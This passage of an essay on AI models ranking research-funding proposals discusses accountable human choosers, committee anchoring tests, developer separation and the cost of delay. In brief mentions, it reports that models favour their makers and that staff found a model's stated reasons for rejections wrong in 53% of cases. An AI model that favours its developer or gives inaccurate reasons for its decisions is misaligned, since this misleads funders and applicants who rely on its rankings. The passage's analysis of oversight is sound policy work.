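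Letting one dissenting judge send a proposal on to human review is sensible, but there is less reason to let that judge fund it. A few funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to rescue one proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Among the rejected papers Wang studied, those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a random draw, and 7.75 percentile points worse than those with the best average scores. The conference had no real tickets, so Wang's comparison used review scores instead. Because it measured average citations, it can't show whether a lone supporter is better at spotting the rare breakthrough.

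Funders can also check for narrowing directly by tracking how varied the methods in their portfolios are. Jimenez and colleagues recommend this, along with funding unorthodox approaches, but say that few funders currently do such tracking.

### A person who answers for each question

In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni proposed that a named researcher should be accountable for each question a research project pursues. That person must endorse the question for reasons they can state and have real authority to reject what an AI system suggests. The rule focuses on accountability because nobody can observe whether a person truly chose a question that a model had already ranked first, but a grant panel can ask the person to defend the question.

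The proposal rests on the same argument as their election analogy, that choosing among research questions is a value judgement people must make for themselves. Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that science is a problem of allocating limited money, time and attention, and that an AI system can't be held accountable for such choices even if it makes them well. Tan has some stake in this conclusion, having built a website where scientists rate research ideas.

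In a robot experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran their system twice, once with a component that stored one researcher's preferences and once without it. The two versions explored different directions, and only the one with the preferences tried adjusting the robot's behaviour after training. The preferences brought no overall gain in scores, so a funder that looked only at scores would have had little basis for choosing between the two directions.

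The main objection is that people may just approve the model's top item. Naming someone could make this worse, because a person who overrules the model and is wrong looks foolish, while one who follows it has an excuse. Requiring reasons for both approvals and rejections would help a little, although a language model can write those too.

Some evidence suggests that people overrule models when that is their specific job. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round at the la Caixa Foundation, two human reviewers reinstated 46 of the 122 proposals that the software had flagged as unlikely to succeed. But they were checking a short list for mistakes, which is easier than questioning a plausible ranking of an entire field.

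The health agency could test its own committee. Members would write down their preferred studies before seeing the model's list, since Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that seeing an AI's answer first anchors people's judgement. Staff would also occasionally move a low-ranked study into the top four and reveal the switch before the agency funded anything. If the committee approved the planted studies as readily as the others, its approval would mean very little. The test would require an extra meeting and lose the agency some goodwill, and members would have to agree to it in advance.

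Human approval is also a poor safeguard if people have to give it too often. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that any physical experiment started by an AI system should need explicit, logged human authorisation. GPT-5's protein project ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. Someone approving each one separately, working eight hours a day with no days off, would have less than two and a half minutes per experiment. It makes more sense for a person to authorise a batch of similar experiments, with limits on cost and danger, and to take responsibility for the question they are meant to settle.

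### Keeping the developer away from the ranking

The company that built a model shouldn't control a ranking that could bring it valuable data. The health agency would write the objective itself, and a university or another body with nothing to gain would run the model and produce the list. The company would not see the candidate studies or adjust the model during the round. Data the agency paid for would go to a public archive, available to everyone on the same terms, where privacy rules allow. The body that ran the model would keep a copy of the exact version it used, if the licence permits, so that outsiders could repeat the ranking and vary the proposals.

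This arrangement prevents direct interference but doesn't remove a preference the model picked up in training. Heidari and Mohseni suggest supporting publicly governed or open models for science, because a few suppliers' design choices can make some questions easier to pursue than others. Such models might be less capable, and a government that controls one may have its own preferences about what gets studied.

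The agency should also publish its scoring rule. Nagarajappa and colleagues point out that staff can trace each decision of a keyword screen to particular words, so an applicant can dispute it and the funder can correct it. Publishing a language model's prompt and version makes its decisions easier to test, but doesn't explain them. A model's stated reasons may not help much either. In 53% of the cases where MIT Solve's model and its staff both rejected an application, the staff thought at least one of the model's listed reasons was wrong.

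Once applicants know the rule, they will tailor their proposals to it. They will include the right words if it uses a keyword list, and may echo the call for proposals if it uses a language model. The funder could publish its aims and criteria beforehand and the exact prompt after the round, though this gives applicants less chance to object in time. Nobody seems to have tested separating the developer from the ranking in research funding. The case for it rests on evidence that models favour their makers and on the history of sponsors favouring their own interests.

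### The cost of delay

The best argument against these safeguards is that they slow down useful research. If a model can identify the studies most likely to save lives, then lives are lost with every grant that goes to a lottery or an audit and every month that a committee spends deliberating. Heidari and Mohseni concede that their approach has a drawback that their replies don't remove. They don't estimate its size, and there seems to be no published estimate for research funding.

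As a rough calculation, if a 10% reserve funds studies that produce half as much value per pound as the model's choices, the agency gives up 5% of the value its spending would otherwise produce. It breaks even if what it learns from the reserve makes the other 90% of its spending about 6% more valuable, or 11% if the reserved studies are worth nothing in themselves. A reserve that exposed one serious blind spot could easily achieve that, but one that found nothing for years would look like waste, even if it had been a sensible precaution.

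Delay can do more harm than lost money. In the Malawi analysis, holding back HIV self-testing to wait for a three-year study was worse than doing no research. A safeguard that runs alongside the main programme, such as a reserve or a random audit, avoids most of this harm, unlike one that makes everything wait for approval.

Heidari and Mohseni answer partly that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands why it works, as they did for more than a century with general anaesthesia. For emergencies, they propose an urgent-need track in which AI could take over the analysis and interpretation without people first understanding the results, though people would still choose the questions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically to use the track, researchers must disclose its use, and the results must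 get priority for later study. An epidemic would probably qualify, but a democratic decision could take weeks, so a funder would need to agree on the rules before the emergency began.
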